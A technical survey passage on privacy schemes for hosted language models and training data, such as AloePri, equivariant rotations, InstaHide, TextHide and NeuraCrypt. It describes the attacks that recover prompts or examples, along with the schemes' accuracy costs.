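Shuffling the coordinates of each state is a weak defence, because the attacker can sort the numbers in both vectors before comparing them. Thomas and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery for all three kinds of permutation that the schemes use. *Hidden No More*, the version presented at ICML 2025, adds that the attack works against several noise-based defences.

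The attack's effect on each protocol depends on who sees the shuffled values. The basic attack requires the model's weights, but *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a post from Ritual, the company behind the attack, mentions an extension to STIP and *CENTAUR* for when the weights are private. The attack is less of a threat to *PermLLM*, which reveals the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the model provider. The attack shows that the permutation hides very little, and it would expose the prompt if an outside company played the user's part in the protocol, but it does not show that *PermLLM*'s model provider can read prompts.

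### How AloePri disguises a model

AloePri, which Lin and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University published in March 2026, adds noise and key matrices to a vocabulary permutation. It is built on what they call covariant obfuscation, in which the data and the weights change together. Let f(x, θ) be the original model's answer to prompt x with weights θ. The definition requires that

f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)) ≈ φ_Y(f(x, θ))

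φ_X disguises the prompt, φ_Θ the weights and φ_Y the answer, and f̃ is the computation that the server runs. The expected distance between the two sides must stay below a constant called the obfuscation error. There must also be a function ψ_Y that exactly undoes φ_Y. If φ_Θ leaves the weights unchanged, the definition reduces to disguising only the data, as most noise-based text protections do.

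In AloePri, φ_X and φ_Y are the same vocabulary permutation. The user's software splits the prompt into tokens, replaces each one using a secret table, and sends the unreadable result to the server. For example, every "Oslo" might become "gasket". The server runs the disguised model in ordinary serving software and returns unreadable text, which the user's software decodes by reversing the table.

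The embedding matrix W_e and the model head W_h become

Π(W_e + noise)P and Q(W_h + noise)Πᵀ

where Π is the vocabulary permutation, and P and Q are key matrices with PQ equal to the identity. Inside the model, every matrix that reads the hidden state has a Q on its left, and every matrix that writes to it has a P on its right.

P makes each hidden state longer, by 256 numbers at the default setting, and Q shortens it again, so these key matrices are not square. This lets each layer write with a different key matrix, whereas a residual connection normally forces the whole model to share one. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, P is (2, 3, −3, 1, 2) and Q is the column (0.5, 1, 1, 4, −2). Then PQ = 1 + 3 − 3 + 4 − 4 = 1. A second key, P′ = (2, 5, −5, 1, 2), also gives P′Q = 1. If one layer writes 3P and the next adds 4P′, multiplying the sum by Q gives 7, the correct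 total. The key matrices are still related, because they all share the parts that make them cancel with Q.

Some of the other changes don't cancel exactly. RMSNorm now divides by the length of the longer vector, which is only roughly proportional to the original length, so Lin and colleagues correct for this with an average ratio. They also reorder the coordinate pairs that rotary position embeddings rotate. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so Lin and colleagues swap only nearby pairs, where the error is small.

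The noise is the largest change. By default, the noise in the embedding matrix has the same standard deviation as the embeddings, and the noise in the head is a fifth as large as the head's weights. The model probably still works because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A noisy row typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with its original, compared with about 0.01 between two random directions in 5,120 dimensions. The user draws the noise only once, so "Oslo" has the same noisy vector in every prompt.

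### What AloePri costs in accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested seven models on exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), programming (HumanEval), everyday physics (PIQA) and instruction following (IFEval). The table gives the change in score in percentage points and the share of tokens that one attack, vocabulary matching, recovered from separate prompts containing personal information.

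| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | HumanEval | PIQA | IFEval | Tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −2.4 | +0.7 | −0.6 | 12.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | +0.1 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −3.1 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −3.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −3.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama3-8B | −2.4 | −5.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −7.3 | −1.9 | 5.9 |
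| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | −1.1 | −2.0 | +0.6 | −2.9 | −2.0 | 4.8 |

The paper's headline accuracy loss of 0.0–3.5% applies only to DeepSeek and is relative to the original score. DeepSeek's largest drop was on PIQA, from 83.84 to 80.96, or 3.4% of the original. Its gain on HumanEval amounts to one more solved problem out of 164. Two smaller models each had a larger drop on one task. Qwen3-MoE lost 7.3 points on PIQA, and Llama3-8B lost 5.6 points on C-Eval. The models chose their tokens partly at random, so changes of about a point mean little.

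These losses are still small for a method that hides both prompt and answer, and the method slows the model only slightly. DeepSeek took 3–8% longer to produce its first token and 3–5% longer for each later one. Transforming DeepSeek beforehand took about eight hours on a 96-core machine without a GPU, compared with three and a half minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model. The user does this step, so needs a full copy of the weights, though only once.

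### What attackers recovered from AloePri

The designers tried the widest range of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The protected model scored 97.1% on SST-2 after fine-tuning, compared with 97.3% for the original, and 80.6% on MMLU, compared with 82.0%.

| Attack | How it works | Tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary matching | multiplies disguised weights together and matches rows to public ones | 13.5 |
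| Invariant attack | compares quantities that the key leaves unchanged | 6.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | looks up the closest public vector | 0.0 |
| Trained inversion | trains a small model to turn disguised vectors into text | 0.0 |
| Internal-state attack | searches for an input that reproduces the observed hidden states | 0.0 |

The zeros are weaker evidence of protection than they seem. A large change of coordinates defeats a nearest-neighbour search even if it hides nothing, as happened with *SentinelLMs*. The internal-state attack has the same weakness, because it tries to match the disguised model's hidden states to those of the public model. The trained inversion attack is a version of InvBert, which recovered far less from ObfusLM than DeepInvert did. DeepInvert might do better here too, although AloePri's key matrices change the vectors much more than ObfusLM does.

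Vocabulary matching is a better test because it uses the cancellation of P and Q that makes the model work. The server holds Π(W_e + noise)P and, from a feed-forward layer, QW_gZ, where W_g is a public weight matrix and Z shuffles its columns. Their product is Π(W_e + noise)W_gZ, which, apart from the noise, is the public product W_eW_g with its rows and columns reordered. The server sorts the values within each row, matches the rows to those of W_eW_g, and combines the guesses from all layers by voting.

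The key matrices therefore give no protection here, and most of the protection comes from the noise. With half the default noise in the embeddings, the attack recovered over 30% of the tokens from Qwen2.5-14B but only 2.6% from Llama3-8B, the only one of the seven models in the table with that setting. With the full noise, it still recovered 25.1% from Qwen3-14B. Lin and colleagues don't explain these differences, so DeepSeek's 4.8% is a poor guide to other models of its size. It is also the only attack result they give for DeepSeek, although in their abstract they attribute the "under 5%" figure to several attacks.

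Personal information was harder to recover than ordinary tokens. The attack extracted 1.1% of names, addresses and similar items from the DeepSeek prompts, and at most 2.6% from the prompts of any model. One likely reason is that a name often spans several tokens, and the attacker must recover all of them.

The paper also proves a privacy bound, but it provides no practical assurance. It assumes that the user first replaces some tokens at random, with privacy parameter ε₁, and shows that AloePri improves this to

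ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂)

where n is the vocabulary size and ε₂ depends on the noise in the weights. With noise as large as the embeddings, the paper's formula makes ε₂ at least π²n. Qwen2.5's embedding matrix has about 152,000 rows, so if ε₁ is 3, the improvement is at most about 10⁻¹¹. The random replacements are optional, and without them the bound is (n − 1)ε₂, which is over 200 billion. Values near 1 would be meaningful. A bound this loose doesn't mean that AloePri leaks everything, only that the case for it rests on the attack tests.

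### Breaking a fixed token mapping

A fixed permutation acts as a substitution cipher with a very large alphabet, so token frequencies in a user's traffic can reveal words. Repeated phrases also help an attacker, because a name such as "Anna Berg" becomes the same disguised pair every time.

Lin and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on Chinese medical questions. The first counts how often each disguised token appears and matches it to public tokens with similar frequencies. The second replaces each disguised token with its frequency rank and uses a transformer, trained on pairs of plain and enciphered text, to translate the ranks into words. The researchers varied how closely the attacker's reference text resembled the user's.

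| Attacker's reference text | Right token in top 10 (%) | Right token in top 100 (%) | BLEU-4 of deciphered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Chinese web text | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Other medical conversations | 0.43 | 3.83 | 0.55 |
| Another part of the same dataset | 3.19 | 16.51 | 2.10 |

BLEU-4 measures overlap in sequences of up to four tokens, with 100 being a perfect match, so even the best deciphered text was unreadable. An attacker can identify few tokens from frequencies alone because most words in a large vocabulary are rare and have similar counts.

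These attacks are fairly weak, however. The first ignores word order, and the second dates from 2021. An attacker could look at which disguised tokens appear next to each other, or use a much stronger language model. A single known prompt would also help. If the server operator learns that a user pasted in a public document, they can read off the mapping for every token in it, and the same mapping holds for all other prompts under that key.

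The server may not need the user's traffic. It has a working model, so it can feed in each disguised token alone and record the probabilities of the next one. If "Oslo" has become "gasket", the probabilities after "gasket" should be roughly those that the public model gives after "Oslo", in a different order. The server could sort the probabilities from each model and match tokens whose sorted lists are similar. It could also use the disguised model to generate as much enciphered text as it needed. The noise makes both methods less reliable, but it can't change the probabilities much without also reducing the model's accuracy. Neither method is among the seven attacks that Lin and colleagues tested, so how many tokens they would recover is unknown.

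### Rotations and private fine-tuning

In the equivariant transformer that Yukhimchuk and colleagues introduced in June 2026, the user keeps the embedding matrix and the model head, and sends the server rotated vectors instead of token numbers. The server returns a rotated hidden state, from which the user chooses the next token locally. The server therefore can't compute next-token probabilities, but the user has to do part of the computation for every token. The head has about a fifth of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, but a much smaller share in large models.

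The design needs a model with single-number normalisation, which Yukhimchuk and colleagues obtained in two ways. They trained models from scratch, using 100,000 updates of 65,536 tokens, or 6.6 billion tokens, for each. They also replaced the normalisation layers in an existing model and trained it briefly on medical abstracts. Its perplexity returned to the original level within 2,000 updates of 8,192 tokens, or about 16 million tokens. But they measured this perplexity on medical abstracts too, so it doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities. They ran no task benchmarks, and their largest model was Llama 3.2 1B.

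Rotations leave the attention scores unchanged, so the server can use these scores to recognise tokens. It runs one of the user's vectors through the model by itself, and each attention head computes a single score from that token's query and key vectors. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so each token gets a fingerprint of 512 scores. A new secret rotation doesn't change the fingerprint, so a server that has linked it to "Oslo" can still recognise the word after the user changes the key.

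Fine-tuning the model does change the fingerprints. In tests on all four models, matching new fingerprints to old ones became much less accurate as fine-tuning continued. A user who wants to discard an exposed key should therefore retrain the model as well. Between retrainings the fingerprints stay the same, and the server can count them as it can count AloePri's disguised tokens. Yukhimchuk and colleagues compare this to solving a substitution cipher but do not test a frequency attack.

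Private fine-tuning also provides much of the protection against attacks on the weights. It used a high learning rate, ten times that of the brief retraining, chosen to move the weights away from the public ones. After this fine-tuning, a nearest-neighbour search on models without a secret rotation found only 14–34% of tokens at the first guess. With the rotation, the strongest attack found at most 1.3%.

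They describe that result as near-random, which slightly overstates the protection. With 100 guesses per token, the same attack found 5.5% of tokens on GPT-2 Medium, compared with about 0.2% by chance. Each run covered only 128 tokens, so the estimates are rough.

A better version of this attack may exist. For each layer b, the attacker multiplies the query and key weights together, which removes the layer's own secret matrix. This gives a public product G_b and a disguised product Ĝ_b, and the attacker looks for one rotation U that minimises

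Σ_b ‖Ĝ_b − U G_b Uᵀ‖²

Yukhimchuk and colleagues used gradient descent, which can get stuck at a poor answer. Because U is orthogonal, each term equals ‖Ĝ_bU − UG_b‖², and Ĝ_bU − UG_b is linear in U. An attacker could drop the requirement that U be orthogonal, fix its overall size, and find the best solution with standard linear algebra, then use that solution as a starting point. Heavy fine-tuning might still defeat this version of the attack, but the published results don't cover that case.

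The company Nesa, which runs models on other people's computers, promotes a related method it developed called Equivariant Encryption. Nesa claims that the method hides the data from those computers with almost no slowdown while preserving the model's results. Testing these claims would mean identifying the method's invariants and attacking each one.

### A learned transformation without a key

In *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (October 2026), Mahendra Roopa and Srikanth Roopa of the company Spinal tested a method that uses no key. They trained a small network of 55.6 million parameters to disguise the user's embeddings before they reach an unmodified Qwen3.8-27B. The network learned to move each embedding away from its original direction while keeping the large model's answers the same. The server returns its answer in plain text, so the method protects at most the prompt.

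Accuracy on 1,490 MMLU questions fell from 82.3% to 80.7%. In total, 68 correct answers became wrong and 45 wrong answers became right, a net loss of 23. Most of the answers that became wrong had barely beaten another option. Among the 73 correct answers with the narrowest lead over the next option, 40% became wrong, compared with 3 of the 597 with the widest lead. AloePri's averages could hide similar changes in both directions, since Lin and colleagues don't report results for individual questions.

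The disguise worked poorly even against a simple lookup that matches each disguised token to the nearest public vector. On average, it hid 30.1% of a prompt's tokens from this lookup. It hid 41.5% in prompts of up to 96 tokens, the length used in training, but only 13.0% in prompts of 385 or more. Applying the disguise at 80% strength hid only 1.1% of tokens and still changed 48 correct answers to wrong ones.

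Roopa and Roopa then attacked their own method. The network replaces an embedding E with Z = E + Δ, and its design confines Δ to at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions. An attacker who can run the network on chosen text knows E, so subtracting it from Z gives Δ. After collecting many values of Δ, the attacker finds the 64 directions that account for most of them, removes those directions from an intercepted vector, and looks up the remainder in the public table.

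For example, if Δ always pointed along the first of three coordinates, the attacker could ignore that coordinate and identify each token from the other two. The same idea broke the glide reflections in *SentinelLMs*, which moved every vector along one known direction.

The attack recovered all 2,794 content tokens in a set of 96 prompts, although 59.7% of the tokens in that set counted as hidden by the lookup measure. Keeping the network secret would not have helped much, because an attacker could train another one by the same recipe. When the attack used one trained network on traffic from another, it recovered every token in all 42 pairings. The attacker must still be able to run some version of the network. Roopa and Roopa expect that observing ordinary traffic would be enough, but have not shown it. They did not test the attack with random noise switched on, and they have not released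 their data or code.

Their method closely follows *OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which does use a key. A trusted third party trains the disguising network, which takes each user's secret key as an additional input, so the same prompt gives different vectors for different users. According to Roopa and Roopa, in *OSNIP*'s own tests an attacker who knew the method recovered everything when there was no key or when using the right one, but nothing when using the wrong one.

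So a key can matter a great deal, but an attack that fails with one wrong key is limited evidence that the key is secure. Cao and colleagues give every user the same trained network, so an attacker who obtains it can run it with thousands of keys and look for patterns the disguised vectors share. An attack trained on many keys, as DeepInvert was, would show whether *OSNIP*'s key protects the text or only stops an attacker who assumes the wrong key.

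Another option is to change the secret at every step. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE that holds the prompt and the answer and sends the ordinary GPU only E + M, where M is a fresh random mask. The GPU multiplies this by the weights W, and the TEE subtracts MW to get the exact result. The paper reports that token recovery fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. Changing the mask removes the fixed mapping, but the method requires the trusted hardware that AloePri was designed to avoid.

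The design builds every mask from the rows of a public matrix so that the TEE can compute MW without having W. The server also has this matrix, which has fewer rows than E has coordinates. Going by the published formula, the server could therefore remove the directions of those rows from E + M, as in the attack on the Qwen transformation, and recover part of E unmasked. How much this reveals depends on how many rows the matrix has.

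## Training data released in keyed form

The designs so far hide the text that a user sends to a trained model. A data owner may instead want to hide the training examples. A hospital, for instance, may want to let outsiders train a model on its X-rays without seeing them. In instance encoding, the owner mixes, masks or otherwise transforms each example before releasing it, and someone else trains a model on the results with ordinary software. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines the approach formally and judges it, like other keyed transformations, by accuracy and leakage.

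The owner can't undo a release, because changing the key does nothing for copies that others already hold.

### One secret matrix for the whole dataset

In the simplest scheme, the owner multiplies every example by the same secret invertible matrix R. Mohan bases a remote training protocol on this idea. If an example is a column of numbers x and the first layer computes Wx, the server receives Rx and WR⁻¹, as with live queries, and R cancels in their product. The first forward pass therefore gives the same loss as it would without the key.

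Training then changes the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts ηδxᵀ from W, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Wx. The server has the right δ but holds Rx instead of x, so it subtracts ηδxᵀRᵀ from WR⁻¹. When the owner multiplies the result by R to remove the key, the weights are

W − ηδxᵀRᵀR

This equals the ordinary update for every possible example only if RᵀR is the identity, which means that R is orthogonal.

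For example, let W = (3, 1), x = (1, 1) and ηδ = 0.1. The ordinary update gives (2.9, 0.9). If R doubles the first coordinate, the server holds the weights (1.5, 1) and the example (2, 1). Their product is still 4, but the update gives (1.3, 0.9). The owner converts this back to (2.6, 0.9), so the first weight has moved four times as far as it should.

If R is a rotation combined with a uniform stretch, using a different learning rate for the first layer corrects the difference. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, breaks the equivalence even for a pure rotation. Mohan allows either an orthogonal or a well-conditioned Gaussian matrix and expects Adam to work, but reports no experiments. Training with another kind of matrix may still produce a good model, but it won't be the same model.

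Mohan's protocol uses the same R for the whole dataset. This makes it weaker than the one-time pad Mohan compares R to, an unbreakable cipher that needs a fresh key for every message. If each example has d numbers, an attacker who knows d linearly independent originals and their encodings can solve for R and decode everything else. Starting from a public checkpoint would make R easier to recover, because a server with both W and WR⁻¹ can often solve for R without any known examples. Mohan's protocol avoids that by starting from random weights and also disguising the hidden layers.

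An attacker may not need matched pairs either. In *NeuraCrypt*, Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) tested a secret linear encoder on chest X-rays. Their attacker had the originals and the encodings but didn't know which original matched which encoding. The attacker searched for an encoder whose outputs had the same overall distribution as the real encodings, and predicted those encodings with 57% less squared error than by always guessing their average.

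### InstaHide and its challenge

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, gave up exact equivalence and used a fresh key for every encoding. (They are a different team from the one behind *DeepInvert*.) The owner blends k images, much as Datamix blends live queries, and then flips the signs of random pixels:

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ)

The random weights λ sum to 1, σ contains a random +1 or −1 for each pixel, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The owner blends the labels with the same weights. The key consists of σ and the choice of images, and the owner draws a new key for every image in every pass through the data.

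The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the designers' comparison with differentially private training.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| InstaHide, 4 private images | 98.2 | 91.4 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| InstaHide, 2 private and 4 public images | 97.4 | 89.6 | 72.1 | – |
| Differential privacy | 98.1 | 72.0 | – | – |

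For the InstaHide rows, the designers encoded the test images too. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 1.4% when they did not.

Their security claim depended on how much computation an attacker would need to find the public images in a blend. For worst-case images, the attacker would have to try nearly every combination, which they estimated would take at least 10¹⁰ steps. They also conjectured that an attacker couldn't even tell which encodings contained the same private image.

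As a challenge, they released 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with the six-image version. Carlini and colleagues, who knew the method but had none of the originals, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 from the encodings in under an hour.

The attackers first took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes σ, since −0.3 and 0.3 both become 0.3. They then trained a neural network on images they had encoded themselves to judge whether two encodings shared a private image, a task the designers had conjectured to be hard. The network was right 91% of the time, and comparing each encoding with four others from a likely group raised this to 96%. Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, so the attackers could group the encodings by shared private image. The blended labels largely reveal the weights λ. Each pixel then gives a system of equations, which the attackers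 solved approximately by treating the public images as random noise. Blending in more public images improves the attack, because a sum of many images looks more like random noise.

In a later version of their paper, Huang, Song and colleagues concede that their security analysis may need revision, but argue that the attack is limited. They say its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, which means 50,000 images would take over 100 million times as long as 100. They add that the attack can't decode a single encoding in isolation, and that in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model by exchanging gradients, an attacker would see gradients instead of encodings.

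The first two objections don't apply to another attack in the same paper by Carlini and colleagues, which decodes single encodings if the attacker has the public images. In a test with three public images per blend, drawn from 9,900 candidates, it identified all three in 69% of cases. Subtracting them leaves the private image. The objection about federated learning is correct, but it also weakens the designers' own security argument. They had argued that gradients reveal no more than the encodings do, so secure encodings would make the whole protocol secure. If an attacker can decode the encodings, that argument no longer shows that the gradients are safe.

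### TextHide on GLUE

*TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, adapts the method to text. Words can't be blended the way pixels can, so each participant in federated learning runs BERT on its sentences to get a vector of 768 numbers for each, then blends the vectors. The participant then flips signs in the blended vector using a mask from a secret pool. The usual setting blends four inputs and has 256 masks. The designers ran their own baselines and averaged five runs, so their comparison with those baselines is more reliable than the one in *SentinelLMs*.

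| Task and metric | Ordinary BERT | TextHide, private data only | TextHide, half public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 72.0 | 65.2 | 54.4 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 52.3 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 86.2 | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 92.4 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 91.7 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| QQP, accuracy | 91.0 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| MNLI, accuracy (matched genres) | 86.1 | 84.0 | – |

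The designers report an average loss of 1.9% with private data only. Using public data as well, which they consider more secure, adds a further 2.5%. RTE accounts for nearly half of the 1.9%, even though it used only 16 masks. The designers attribute its 6.8-point drop to unstable training on a small dataset, but the drop is several times the standard deviation between runs.

*TextHide* claims that recovering text from the blended vectors would require solving a hard computational problem, and it reports tests of two attacks. The first tries to reconstruct an input from its gradients. It succeeded 82% of the time without protection and never with both blending and a mask, but the test used images because code for the text version wasn't available. The second searches for the sentence whose ordinary vector is closest to the protected one. On CoLA, it found the right sentence 99.3% of the time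 without protection, 11.1% with blending alone and 0.0% with both blending and a mask. As with *SentinelLMs*, a failed search is weak evidence of security, because the attacker could first remove the sign flips by taking absolute values.

Xie and Hong (2021), in *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*, recovered private training text from TextHide in experiments on two sentence-classification datasets. In a follow-up, Xie and Hong (2022) attributed this vulnerability to TextHide's lack of a theoretical privacy guarantee. They revised the encoding with differential privacy, which provides a provable guarantee but reduces accuracy somewhat.

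### NeuraCrypt and known X-rays

In NeuraCrypt, the key is a neural network with random weights. A hospital cuts each X-ray into 256 patches, passes every patch through the network, adds a secret vector for its position and shuffles the patches. It then publishes the encoded patches with the diagnoses. Only someone with the private network can apply a model trained on this data to new X-rays.

Yala and colleagues measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. Averaged over five conditions, AUC was 80% with and without encoding on one hospital's data. On another hospital's data, it was 79% with encoding and 77% without. When the two hospitals pooled their data under separate keys, AUC was 82%, the same as without encoding. Individual results varied by up to three points between runs, so there was no measurable loss. The unprotected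 baseline used the same small transformer, and a stronger model might have shown a loss from encoding.

The designers proved "perfect privacy" only for an ideal scheme that randomly swaps each possible image for another with the same diagnosis. They say the proof doesn't cover their network, and they released a challenge to test the network's privacy.

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the first part of that challenge, in which the attacker has all the original images and must match them to their encodings. They matched all 14,643 in under six hours on one machine.

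They began with simple statistics of each patch, such as the mean and spread of its numbers, which partly survive the private network. A classifier trained on these statistics recognised matching patches up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining all the patches raised accuracy to over 95% for whole images. But each encoding has more than 14,000 wrong candidates, so even a 2% error rate produces hundreds of false matches, and only about 2% of the first pairings were correct. The position vectors then helped them undo the shuffling, because encoded patches from the same place resemble each other. This raised the share of correct pairings to about half, and repeating the matching with better estimates paired the rest.

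The attackers can also train a copy of the private network on the recovered pairs. About 60 correct pairs contain enough information to determine the network. With the copy, the attackers can recognise any further images that the hospital encodes under the same key.

In a reply that Carlini and colleagues printed in full, NeuraCrypt's designers concede that it is insecure in this setting, but argue that the setting is unrealistic because an attacker who already has every X-ray has no reason to attack. They also point out that the second part of the challenge, in which the attacker has only the encodings and other public X-rays, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues agree that they can't break NeuraCrypt from encodings alone, but answer that cryptographers normally require security even against attackers who know some of the originals, and that an attacker could obtain some by visiting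 the hospital as a patient.

An attacker who has somebody's X-ray has a reason to match it to the dataset, since a match reveals that the person is included and which diagnosis the hospital published. The designers are right that the attack doesn't reconstruct unknown X-rays.

### What a useful encoding must reveal

These encodings are hard to secure because they must keep the information that models learn from them, such as whether a lung has collapsed in an encoded X-ray. If the same encodings can also be used to train models that predict sex, age group and other traits, an attacker with those models can narrow down who the patient is. Twenty independent yes-or-no traits would distinguish about a million people. Carlini and colleagues prove a version of this in their InstaHide paper, showing that the more accurately models can learn many unrelated labels from the same encodings, the more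 reliably an attacker can tell two encoded examples apart.

That proof didn't allow for a secret key. "NeuraCrypt is not private" notes that the same attack works on keyed encodings if the attacker can get chosen examples encoded under the owner's key. The paper also proves that anyone who could build NeuraCrypt's ideal scheme could extract a nearly perfect classifier from the encoder, and so would have no need to train one. This rules out the ideal scheme but not every weaker guarantee.

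Researchers have since worked on such guarantees. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) still describes instance encoding as a popular heuristic and derives limits on how accurately an attacker can invert a given encoder. It warns that squared error can be a misleading measure of privacy, because a reconstruction with a large error may still reveal the sensitive part of the data.

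*Decoy* (2026) also uses a secret rotation, here to protect the numbers that a time-series model learns to predict. Its attacks on earlier encodings had up to 95% less error on average than guessing the midpoint of the known range. Its defence reshapes the numbers towards a Gaussian distribution, rotates them and removes their overall length, which a rotation would otherwise preserve. If the reshaped data are perfectly Gaussian, their distribution is the same in every direction, so an attacker cannot find the rotation by aligning its shape. For that ideal case, the paper proves a minimum reconstruction error even against an attacker who knows the original distribution. In tests on four datasets, no attack that relied on the range alone beat the midpoint guess.

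### Memorised examples in the finished model

Even if nobody can read the released examples, a model trained on them may reveal some, because models memorise part of their training data. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) studies a strict test of this, in which an attacker who has the model and every training record except one tries to reconstruct the missing record.

Suppose a clinic has a server train a text generator on patient notes disguised with an orthogonal R, and then offers the model to its staff. The clinic's software holds the key, so it encodes each query x and runs the trained model f̃. With plain gradient descent,

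f̃(Rx) = f(x)

where f is the model that the clinic would have obtained from the readable notes. Staff therefore get exactly the answers that f would give. If f would complete "Anna Berg was admitted with" with her real diagnosis, so will the protected model. The key stops someone who steals f̃ without R from asking the question in readable form, but it does nothing against a person whose queries the clinic encodes for them.

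For exact transformations, this follows from the algebra. InstaHide and TextHide train a different model, and blending may well reduce memorisation because the network is never trained on an unblended example. The main attack tests in the three design papers target encodings, gradients or the private encoder, so they don't measure this effect.

How much an attacker can extract also depends on what they already know. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines an attack that reconstructs training data from a network's weights, and proves that when the data don't span the whole input space, infinitely many training sets fit the weights equally well, some arbitrarily far from the real one. In its experiments, reconstructions of CIFAR images got worse as the attacker knew less about the range of possible values. An attacker who queries a text model may do better, because they know the language and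 perhaps the patient's name.

Differential privacy during training limits memorisation, and an owner can combine it with an orthogonal key. The standard method shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds noise of equal strength in every direction. An orthogonal key changes neither the length of a gradient nor the distribution of the noise, so the privacy guarantee and the expected accuracy are the same as without the key. The owner still has to trust the server to add the noise.

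## Models trained to fail without the key

A model's owner may worry less about the training data than about someone copying the model and using it without paying. Several designs therefore train the model to depend on a secret key, so that a stolen copy performs badly without the key even if the thief has all the weights.

Judging such a lock requires more than one accuracy measurement. Accuracy with the right key shows how much utility legitimate users lose. Accuracy with a wrong key or no key shows whether the lock has any effect, but it only tests the lock against a weak attacker. A real thief probably has some labelled data and can fine-tune the stolen model until it works again, so designers also need to measure accuracy after fine-tuning. Ideally they would compare this with the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on the same data, but they rarely do.

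### Scrambled images

In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) locked an image classifier by training ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on shuffled pictures. They cut each picture into blocks of M × M pixels and reordered the 3M² colour values in every block with the same secret permutation. An authorised user shuffles each new picture with the same key.

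A year later, the same two researchers added two other transformations in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021). Negative/positive flipping replaces each value v in a secret selection with 255 − v. Format-preserving encryption uses a password to replace the selected values with other numbers of up to three digits.

The table gives their accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing gets 10%. The unprotected model scored 95.45%. Each cell lists accuracy with the right key, with wrong keys (averaged over 1,000 keys) and with ordinary pictures.

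| Block size M | Shuffling | Flipping | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.8 / 36.4 / 31.4 | 95.3 / 18.4 / 13.9 | 93.8 / 15.7 / 38.8 |
| 4 | 92.6 / 20.2 / 27.8 | 93.4 / 12.7 / 12.2 | 92.3 / 18.4 / 37.1 |
| 8 | 86.4 / 17.0 / 14.4 | 91.5 / 71.4 / 79.5 | 92.0 / 47.1 / 37.3 |
| 16 | 77.2 / 10.6 / 13.4 | 92.7 / 88.3 / 89.0 | 91.4 / 72.9 / 29.4 |

The 2020 results for shuffling were almost the same, with right-key accuracy of 94.70%, 92.26% and 86.98% at the three smaller block sizes. Larger blocks reduce accuracy more because ResNet-18 slides small filters across the picture to find patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks those patterns. Nothing in the weights cancels the key, so the network has to learn to classify images despite the shuffling.

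Flipping reduces accuracy less, but with large blocks it barely protects the model. At M = 16 there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys, yet a random wrong one gives 88.3% accuracy. This is probably because each filter passes over every position in a block, so it is trained on so many local patterns of flips that it learns to work with nearly all of them, including those that other keys produce.

Ordinary pictures sometimes give higher accuracy than pictures transformed with a wrong key, so a thief would try ordinary pictures first. Results also vary between datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, shuffling at M = 2 gave 73.0% accuracy with the right key but still 46.6% with wrong ones.

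*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) studies a related failure, which it calls key absorption. The owner draws a vector from a secret subspace and uses it to shift or rescale the network's hidden states. If the network is trained only to answer correctly with the right key, it may learn to ignore the vector. A ResNet-18 that used rescaling scored 90.4% with the right key, 90.1% with a wrong key and 81.8% with none. Shifting the hidden states instead cut wrong-key accuracy to 31.7%.

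Yan's preferred remedy is to train the model on wrong keys too, rewarding it for assigning those inputs an extra "reject" label. A thief could delete that label and take the next-best answer. Yan proves that wrong-key accuracy falls as training continues, but the proof accounts only for the probability that moves to the reject label, so it doesn't cover this attack. Yan also acknowledges that the lock fails against someone who has the weights and a small amount of labelled data.

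### Keys inside the network, and what fine-tuning undoes

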